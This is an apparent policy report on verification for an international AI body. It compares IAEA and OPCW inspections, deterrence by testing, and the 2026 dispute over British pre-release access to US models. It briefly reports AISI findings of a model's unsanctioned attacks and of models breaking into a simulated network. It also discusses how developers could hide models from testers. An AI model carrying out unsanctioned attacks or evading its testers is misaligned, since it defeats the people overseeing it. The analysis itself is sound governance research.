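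The main legal change was the Additional Protocol, a model supplementary agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. States that accept it have to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The agency had previously concentrated on whether declared material was still where it should be. The IAEA says that with the protocol it also aims to give credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities".

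Detecting a false declaration takes more than additional measurements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA analysts compare a state's declarations with the agency's inspection results and with other information. This other information includes open sources, such as news reports and scientific papers, which the agency collects in a database updated twice a day. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to be consistent with evidence that the state does not control.

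A state has to agree to the protocol, and a government with a secret programme has an obvious reason not to. Inspectors also cannot search a whole country. But the change is relevant to an AI body because the IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq by combining more data with more access.

Krawec suggests that anyone could build an open-source database for AI fairly quickly, without permission from states or developers. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware would be harder, since they would require an organisation with the power to demand them. So even a body that only collects data might need some legal power over developers to get more than they choose to publish.

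### Weak enforcement

One objection is that the world usually finds out about serious violations and then does too little. The North Korean case supports this, as does Wasil's (2024) observation in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and depends on the Security Council and the major powers. The Council backed sanctions on Iran, but Russia's support protected Syria from tougher measures over chemical weapons. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) conclude that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

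The formula multiplies detection by response, so a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. If states respond to only a fifth of detections, d × r cannot exceed 0.2 even if the body catches every violation, and spending money on better tests would not improve deterrence. In the invented case, improving detection can help only when r is above 0.25.

An AI treaty could easily fall below that level. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and each country has a veto in the UN Security Council. Neither is likely to let the Council impose sanctions on it. Research on AI verification offers little help here, partly because much of it deals only with detection. Scher and Thiergart, for example, exclude enforcement from their review.

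However, countries can respond without the Council. In Gan's scenario, a country that discovers cheating restarts its own development. No other government has to agree, and the country has a strong interest in acting, so r could be high. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a more aggressive proposal in which rivals deter one another by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Such threats might also make a response more likely, but a false alarm could then start a conflict.

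If governments respond on their own, it matters even more whether they believe the evidence. Panda distinguishes the IAEA's work, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes are civilian, from arms control, in which rivals check one another's compliance with an agreement. A pause between the United States and China would be closer to arms control. Each government would probably trust its own analysts more than an international body's verdict, so it could find the body's raw results more useful than a conclusion.

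Inspections may also deter more violations than the record shows. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that there is little evidence of the IAEA preventing a diversion in time. But a government that decided not to risk cheating would leave little evidence of that decision. Known violations come from the governments that inspections failed to deter, so they can't show how often inspections succeed.

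Detection can also make a response more likely. North Korea's plutonium samples helped the IAEA's Board reach a formal finding, and no member of the Security Council voted against the resolution. The resolution was weak, but the Council probably would not have agreed on anything stronger with only a North Korean declaration and American satellite images. Good tests could therefore raise r as well as d, as long as governments accept the results.

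### Models that nobody shows the tester

Hidden models are a problem for deterrence by testing because testers never see them. The IAEA faced a similar problem in North Korea, where inspectors sampled the plutonium that the government chose to present. They could still learn about undeclared activity because the plutonium and the waste carried traces of their history.

An AI model may reveal less about other projects. The closest equivalent to the North Korean mismatch would be a model that performed much better than its declared training should allow. The developer might have used undeclared computing or trained the model on the answers of a stronger hidden one. But better algorithms could also explain the mismatch, so it would justify asking questions but prove very little. The body would need both test results and computing data to notice it.

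A rational violator would therefore hide the banned model, and testing would barely raise the chance of detection. On this view, the 0.6 in the table is too optimistic, because it applies only to violators who let the body see what they have built.

Testing can still help by keeping violators from selling their models openly. A developer can't keep a model secret while selling it to millions of customers, so if the body tests every model on sale, the developer has to give up either the violation or the customers. Suppose that hiding a model halves the gain from it, so G falls from 1 to 0.5 while L stays at 3. The chance of detection needed to deter a violation then drops to about 0.14, and data alone, at 0.15, is just enough to deter the hidden project. Both methods are needed in this example, because the violator could keep the full gain if the body only had data, and could hide the model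 at little risk if the body only ran tests.

The deterrent effect is probably strongest for companies, which need customers, and weakest for governments. A military project loses little by staying secret, because its model was never meant for sale.

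## Do inspectorates lose trust when they reach conclusions?

People who would limit an AI body to sharing data expect states to stop trusting it once it starts judging them. Two existing inspectorates offer a partial test of this. In 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on such weapons, gained the power to say who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its obligations. If judging is what turns governments against an inspectorate, both bodies should have had less conflict with governments before those dates than after them.

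### Naming the attackers in Syria

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission works out whether somebody used chemical weapons in a particular incident in Syria, but it isn't allowed to say who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate team to identify the attackers, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran together. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*, so Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted for the team.

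The joint team blamed both sides in the war. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) reports that the team held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The team also found that the jihadist group ISIL had used chemical weapons at Marea and Um-Housh.

Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* gives the vote as 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The vote came two days before the team reported on Khan Shaykhun, but about a year after it had first blamed Syrian forces. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* records that a second American draft failed by the same margin on 16 November. The next day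 Japan proposed 30 more days for negotiation. Twelve members voted in favour but Russia vetoed that too, according to Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017), and the team's work ended.

These vetoes are the best evidence that a body loses support when it reaches conclusions, because Russia voted for the team before it had named anyone responsible and ended it afterwards. But most of the Council still wanted the team to continue. Russia was also prepared to keep an investigation going on terms it liked better, since it had drafted its own one-year extension. Bolivia later put that draft to a vote, and it lost by 4 votes to 7 with 4 abstentions, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

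Britain and its allies then took the matter to the conference of OPCW member states, where Russia has no veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference told the OPCW's own staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's SIPRI chapter *Chemical weapons*. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against, and so did India, South Africa and the Philippines.

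Opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October the OPCW's Executive Council failed to adopt the 2019 budget, which included that funding, although 27 members voted for it and only 5 against. The full conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. It also voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how the OPCW would use its new power.

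### The findings and the penalty

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and published its first report in April 2020, on three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. In two of them, according to the team's account quoted in Al-Bab (2020), a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital, and five days later a Syrian jet dropped a bomb containing sarin. Reports on Saraqib, Douma, Marea and Kafr Zeita followed between 2021 and 2026. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team has attributed to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president until December 2024.

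The OPCW's Kafr Zeita report (2026) shows how much work an attribution takes. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and considered data from 13 samples. They commissioned chemical analyses of the gas cylinder's corrosion, paint and brass valve, and used the results to assess whether somebody could have staged the scene. They concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom they could name. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding commissions.

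The team establishes facts, and the OPCW's member states decide what follows. The team has no authority to make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. But as in the nuclear test ban, establishing the facts comes close to finding a breach, because the treaty forbids any use of chemical weapons.

On 21 April 2021, nine days after the second report came out, member states responded by suspending Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* notes that the OPCW had never done this to a member before. To get its rights back, Syria had to declare its remaining chemical weapons and production sites and resolve the gaps in its original declaration, according to HSToday.

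The findings do not appear to have reduced general support for the OPCW. Of the states that voted for or against, 77 per cent backed the attribution power in 2018 and 85 per cent backed the suspension in 2021. The comparison is rough, because the two votes were about different things and abstentions rose from 26 to 34. The OPCW did, however, lose consensus among its members. According to a United Nations meeting record, Russia complained that the suspension broke with a long-standing practice of deciding by consensus and further damaged the OPCW's credibility.

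Syria's attitude changed after Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the attribution team full access to the country for the first time. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, AP (2026) reported. The decision was by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency. Syria says it has since handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported in November.

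### Attacks on the fact-finders

Russia targeted the OPCW before the OPCW had the power to assign blame on its own. On 13 April 2018, more than two months before the vote to grant that power, Dutch intelligence officers stopped a group of Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters in The Hague, according to the Dutch defence minister's account, cited by McLeish. Russia had several possible motives. The OPCW had helped to run the joint team that blamed Syria, and that spring it was also examining the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England.

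The longest dispute over evidence also began with a report that blamed nobody. In March 2019, three months before the attribution team started work, the Fact-Finding Mission concluded that a chemical attack took place at Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018. Critics accused the OPCW of suppressing evidence. TRANSCEND's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article hostile to the organisation, alleges that the OPCW left out a meeting in Germany at which toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The attribution team consulted a different toxicologist and blamed the Syrian air force in 2023.

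Not naming the attacker gave the mission little protection, because anyone could guess whom a chemical attack at Douma would implicate. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the attack killed 43 people and was part of an offensive that returned the area to government control. People who wanted to shield the government had to dispute the mission's chemical findings.

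An AI body would find it even harder to avoid naming who is responsible. Its testers always know whose model they are testing, whereas a chemist can find chlorine at a site without knowing who released it. Even a bare result such as "3 of 10" is about a particular company and, by extension, its host state. If the rule is a simple numerical limit, readers can tell whether the result breaks it.

### The IAEA and Iran since June 2025

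At the IAEA, inspectors gather evidence and the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states decide whether a country has complied. The Board's decisions on Iran therefore reflect governments' interests as well as the inspectors' work. The table compares the two.

| Date | What the inspectors had reported | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had not explained | Iran is in non-compliance |
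| 20 November 2025 | No access to the bombed sites; checks on enriched uranium long overdue | Iran must report on both "without delay" (19 for, 3 against, 12 abstaining) |
| June 2026 | Still no access to the bombed sites | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it |
| 9 September 2026 | The agency cannot verify the status of the facilities or the material | Iran's non-compliance goes to the Security Council (23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining) |

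The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports the board's decisions of June 2025 and 2026, and Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* reports the vote of November 2025. Russia, China and Niger cast the three opposing votes both times. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal of access, but it seems to confuse the finding with the later resolution. The original finding concerned the uranium traces the IAEA had been investigating since 2018.

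Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader.

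The IAEA calculated that, before the first attacks, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is left or where all of it is. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean that the inspectors found a diversion.

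The timing does not show whether inspectors lost access because of the Board's judgement or because of the war, since the judgement and the first bombs came a day apart. Iran's conditions point mostly to the war. On 15 November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until Iran's demands were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) adds that he suspected the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

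Some evidence points the other way. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna blames the end of that agreement on the European governments' confrontational approach and a Board resolution that followed. Iran had also warned before the November 2025 vote that a resolution would harm cooperation. But it had already kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for months, and that resolution mainly asked for information and access. The referral to the Security Council in September 2026 was a much harsher step, yet some cooperation continued, and inspectors were at Bushehr three days later.

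Gharibabadi's suspicion would also be a problem for a body that only collected data and judged no one. A chip inventory would help anyone planning to attack the largest data centres, so a government that feared sabotage might refuse to share it.

### What the governments disputed

A government that rejects an inspectorate's conclusion may object to the evidence, the interpretation of that evidence, the inspectorate's authority to draw the conclusion, or the consequences. These objections call for different remedies. Better measurements can help with a dispute about evidence, but they won't satisfy a government whose real objection is to sanctions.

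*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (Al-Sabbagh, 2018) gives eight reasons for Syria's vote against the attribution power in June 2018. Three were about the motives and methods of the proposal's sponsors, such as the charge that they wanted to topple the Syrian government. Two were about the OPCW's mandate, and two were about the damage the decision would do. In the only one about evidence, Syria argued that the sponsors were presenting unresolved technical questions as settled. Once the OPCW had accused it directly, Syria began to dispute the facts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reports that Syria called the 2021 report on Saraqib "fabricated".

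Russia's objection was almost entirely legal. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, told the conference that the treaty gave no part of the OPCW the power to attribute blame. He said states would have to amend the treaty to create that power, and that otherwise attribution belonged to the Security Council. This was hard to take at face value, because Russia had vetoed the Council's own attribution team seven months earlier. Under Russia's argument, nobody could have named an attacker without Russia's permission.

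The legal point still had some force. The 2018 decision relied on the conference's general authority to deal with any question about the treaty and to review compliance. It singled out Syria, while elsewhere the OPCW could help identify attackers only if the state where the attack happened asked. A government could reasonably object to a majority vote giving the OPCW a new power to identify attackers twenty years after that government joined. The founders of an AI body could avoid this dispute by deciding at the start who may draw which conclusions, though some states might then refuse to join.

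In Iran's case, the central measurement was hardly in dispute. Iran's mission in Vienna published a long list of objections to the IAEA's September 2026 report, most of them about law and politics. The mission argues that the safeguards agreement does not provide for wartime, that the attacks made normal inspections impossible and that the Security Council's old sanctions resolutions have expired. It also disputes what the evidence shows, accusing the agency of reopening questions that the two sides had settled on technical grounds. In a joint statement on the referral, Iran, Russia and China warned against politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

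In some of its complaints, Iran faults the IAEA for judging too little. Iran's mission objects that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, never condemned the attacks on facilities under IAEA safeguards, although Iran had warned him in a letter two days before they began. An inspectorate can evidently lose a government's trust by staying silent when that government wants it to condemn someone else.

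In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the case to question how much credibility can achieve. He thinks an AI inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. In his view, the IAEA largely had the equivalent of both. Nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about Iran, he writes, yet "bombs are still falling". That is a little overstated, since Iran does reject some of the agency's conclusions. But his main point holds, because the parties accepted that the stockpile existed and the war was about what to do with it.

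Brundage calls the remaining disagreement a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment fairly well. They have much more trouble establishing whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. He expects a similar problem in AI. A monitoring body might be able to track the ten most capable models but not the top thousand, and it might be unable to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The decisive change in AI might also happen within hours, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon.

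Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. He thinks AI chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, dominates advanced chip manufacturing and another, ASML, supplies the essential machines. He also considers it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. On that view, the political agreement around the inspectors failed.

### Hard cases

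Inspectorates may be controversial because of the cases they handle, whether or not they reach conclusions. Suppose 10 of 100 inspected governments have something to hide and will fight any inquiry, and the inspectorate issues formal conclusions only about those 10. Every conclusion would then come with a dispute, even if the conclusions caused none of the disputes. To tell whether the cases or the conclusions cause disputes, we need to look at hard cases in which the inspectorate reached no conclusion, and at conclusions that no powerful government had a reason to resist.

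Syria has examples of both. The Fact-Finding Mission did not assign blame for Douma, and critics attacked it anyway. In January 2026 the attribution team's Kafr Zeita report blamed the Syrian air force. The team used the same methods and standard of proof as before, and the Syrian government helped it. The accusation was as serious as the earlier ones, but the accused were no longer in power. The joint team's conclusions about ISIL were a similar case, because no government had an interest in defending ISIL.

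The OPCW's supporters have interests too. In March 2026 the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of states, praised the team's work as professional and impartial. Those states had wanted the OPCW to have the power to attribute chemical attacks. Praise from a government that likes an inspectorate's findings is no better evidence of the inspectorate's quality than criticism from a government that dislikes them.

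The IAEA's longer history also suggests that an inspectorate can find against a country without permanently losing access to it. In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. According to Wasil's account of the deal, Iran agreed nine years later to extensive IAEA inspections in exchange for relief from those sanctions. The sanctions were part of the reason it negotiated. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) credits the IAEA with discovering several cases of non-compliance and helping to reverse most of them, "including thus far in Iran", though the Iranian example is now out of date.

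A body that declines to reach conclusions may seem trustworthy partly because little depends on what it says. Nobody quarrelled with the CTBTO when it refused to judge the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020, but its answer could not have led to an inspection or penalty, because the test-ban treaty is not in force. If a CTBTO bulletin could trigger an inspection of a Chinese or American test site, both governments would probably examine much more closely how its analysts locate tremors.

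Still, reaching conclusions can lose an inspectorate support. The joint team in Syria lost Russia's support after naming Syrian forces, and a body that had only confirmed the use of chemical weapons might have lasted longer, as the Fact-Finding Mission has. We also can't tell from two famous cases how often everyone accepts an inspectorate's conclusions, because accepted conclusions rarely make the news. But the cases suggest that opposition comes mainly from the accused government and its allies, and depends heavily on what they stand to lose.

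That is not reassuring for an AI body, because almost every important test would concern a model from the United States or China. People already dispute the scoring and test software used in AI evaluations, so either government could find plenty of technical objections to a result, whatever its real reason for disliking it.

### The right to answer back

Governments may also resist an inspectorate because they have no good way to contest its conclusions. A small research team at an AI safety hackathon looked for this problem in 128 arms-control agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. The team coded each agreement for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding).

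The stronger an agreement's inspection rights were, the more it tended to demand of the inspected states, but their right to object did not increase as much. Most agreements had no strong inspections and relied on declarations and talks. Agreements between two parties had stronger inspection and heavier duties than agreements among many countries, which offered more consultation.

The results are tentative. They appeared in a forum post that gives neither the scores nor the strength of the correlations, so readers cannot tell how large the gap is or whether other coders would have found it. The pattern also comes from comparing treaties with one another, so it does not show that a typical treaty's monitoring powers outgrow its appeal procedures over time. And as the post acknowledges, coding can establish that a mechanism exists but not whom it affects. For example, the Non-Proliferation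 Treaty looks mild on these measures, even though it puts the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and does not subject the nuclear powers' arsenals to the same scrutiny.

The author fears that an AI body would repeat this arrangement, with most countries being consulted while the few that own the computing power decide what counts as compliance. Countries that consider such a system unfair may leave it or never join. India, for example, rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons.

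It is less clear that better recourse would have helped in Syria or Iran. Syria could speak and vote in the OPCW conference in 2018, and the IAEA circulated Iran's letters to its members before the Board voted in September 2026. Neither government accepted the outcome. A right to have independent experts re-examine the evidence would have been stronger than a right to complain, but a government that knows it is guilty has little use for a re-examination. It might persuade undecided states, and there were many of them. When the OPCW suspended Syria, 34 states abstained, more than twice as many as voted against.

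## What happened when governments began testing AI models?

Three government bodies already do some of the work an international body might do. Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since 2023 with their developers' consent. In the United States, CAISI also relies on consent, and it assesses AI systems from countries the US government regards as adversaries. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

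### Three government testers

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Research and testing to inform government | Testing and voluntary standards; assessing "adversary" systems | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models |
| Access | Developers may refuse | Developers may refuse, except where a model is public | The office can demand it |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
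| Money | £360 million in government backing | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Publication | Detailed reports on selected models | Guidance, but no recent reports on particular models' safety | Must protect trade secrets |
| Answers to | British ministers | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The European Commission |

AISI is the most successful of the three so far. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect, and it has recruited strong technical staff even though companies pay more. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only Parliament could give it that power by passing a law.

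The United States has most of the frontier developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's funding at £360 million. An AP story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

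CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since also been CAISI's acting director. In the autumn the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

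In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. CAISI still publishes other work, but the public cannot see what it concluded about the safety of particular models. It issued ten voluntary practices with two security agencies for handling incidents during training and testing. It also helped the company Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Scale kept the questions from the models beforehand to make the results more reliable.

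AISI publishes more, though it chooses what to publish. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given it their latest models before release, the government replied that it does not give a "running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's reports therefore contain a great deal about the models it tested, but readers can't learn from them about any it missed. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

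None of the three is independent of government. Two former officials told AP that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could mute or alter findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI could gain influence and still have its findings muted or altered.

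AISI faces a different kind of pressure, because a company that dislikes its report could refuse to let it test the next model. There is little sign that this has stopped AISI from publishing unfavorable results. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks less than a month after OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI kept working with AISI.

### The EU's power to demand a model

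Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The office would normally first ask a developer for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. Before either kind of evaluation, it has to consult a board of member-state representatives, and it may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

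The office can request access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Before asking, the office may open a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

Fines under Article 101 have been available since 2 August 2026. The limit is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

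This goes well beyond anything AISI or CAISI can do, but the duties apply only to developers who offer a model in the EU. A developer that keeps a model inside the United States, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1 at its launch, would probably have no duties to the AI Office for that model. Around the same time, Anthropic gave an older model, Mythos 5, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

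The EU also has no authority over the host state. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the June 2026 directive, which led the company to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the AI Office had demanded access during those weeks, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law, and a European fine would have punished it for the US government's decision.

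The AI Office is also the kind of judge that opponents of international testing worry about, because the Commission can test a model, decide that its developer has broken the rules and impose the penalty. The developer can at least take the Commission to court, and member states accepted the court's authority when they joined the EU. By early December the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, too short a time to learn much about how developers will respond.

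### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

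Anthropic did not explain the decision directly. In its announcement, it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that his institute had not been singled out, since no organisation outside the United States had the model.

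That explanation leaves a puzzle, because Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had earlier limited to selected American organisations too. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week, so there was no complete ban on British testing at the start of September.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons given by a senior official: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, and the developers were American companies, so this was American policy "with every new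 frontier model that comes out".

An executive order in June was a step towards such a policy. It lets developers voluntarily give the US government a preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI could therefore lose access under rules that neither it nor the public could read.

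The British government played the matter down in public. An official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the government's statement stressed close cooperation with the US government and the companies, and said that "these risks do not stop at national borders", as Business Standard reported. The timing was awkward because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had spent that week at the UN promoting AISI as a leading institution in AI safety and Britain as an honest broker between other countries.

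The administration dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and The Business Times carried Reuters' account in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Trump's spokespeople gave Reuters no immediate explanation. In a speech the next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI would again get the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

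Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because 40 days had passed since its release.

AISI has since published another large evaluation of OpenAI's models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, which took five months to build. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI and OpenAI evidently kept cooperating after the dispute. The new results don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its newest models with AISI.

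### How a host state can shut out a tester

AISI had built relationships with the companies for almost three years, but its access also depended on a government that had made it no binding promise. AISI announced in April 2024 that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but that agreement did not stop the White House from making its request. The danger was already known. In July 2026, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* used the June export controls to show how quickly decisions made abroad could affect Britain.

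For a closed model, then, the developer's consent is not enough. The White House made a request, without needing to threaten anybody in public, and one of the two companies appears to have complied. Companies that want government contracts, or fear another export ban, have good reasons to agree to such requests.

A host state that allows foreign testing can still make it much less useful by insisting on testing first. If a developer makes a model available six weeks before release and the host state's review takes four, a foreign tester gets two weeks. An international body that also had to wait for the host state's allies might not get the model until release day, too late to give early warning.

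Testing on the developer's premises protects the model's weights, or parameters, but it might not avoid the problem. The June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, and an international body's staff would be mostly foreign nationals. A similar order could deny them access even if they tested the model in San Francisco on the company's own computers.

Open-weight models are an exception. AISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking Beijing. Most leading American models are closed, while many leading Chinese ones are open, so a tester that relies on consent can always examine the open Chinese models but sometimes loses access to the American ones. An international body in that position would look biased even if its tests were fair.

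### More assurance, more disclosure

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* offers a general explanation for why governments resist inspection. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being monitored. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. They find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. On this account, two governments could fail to sign a treaty even if both preferred one to an arms race.

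Invented numbers show how this could apply to testing AI:

| Access given to the tester | Chance of finding a dangerous ability | Chance of a serious leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, safeguards on | 30% | 0.1% |
| Queries, safeguards off | 60% | 0.5% |
| Model's internals, on the developer's premises | 75% | 2% |
| Copy of the weights | 80% | 5% |

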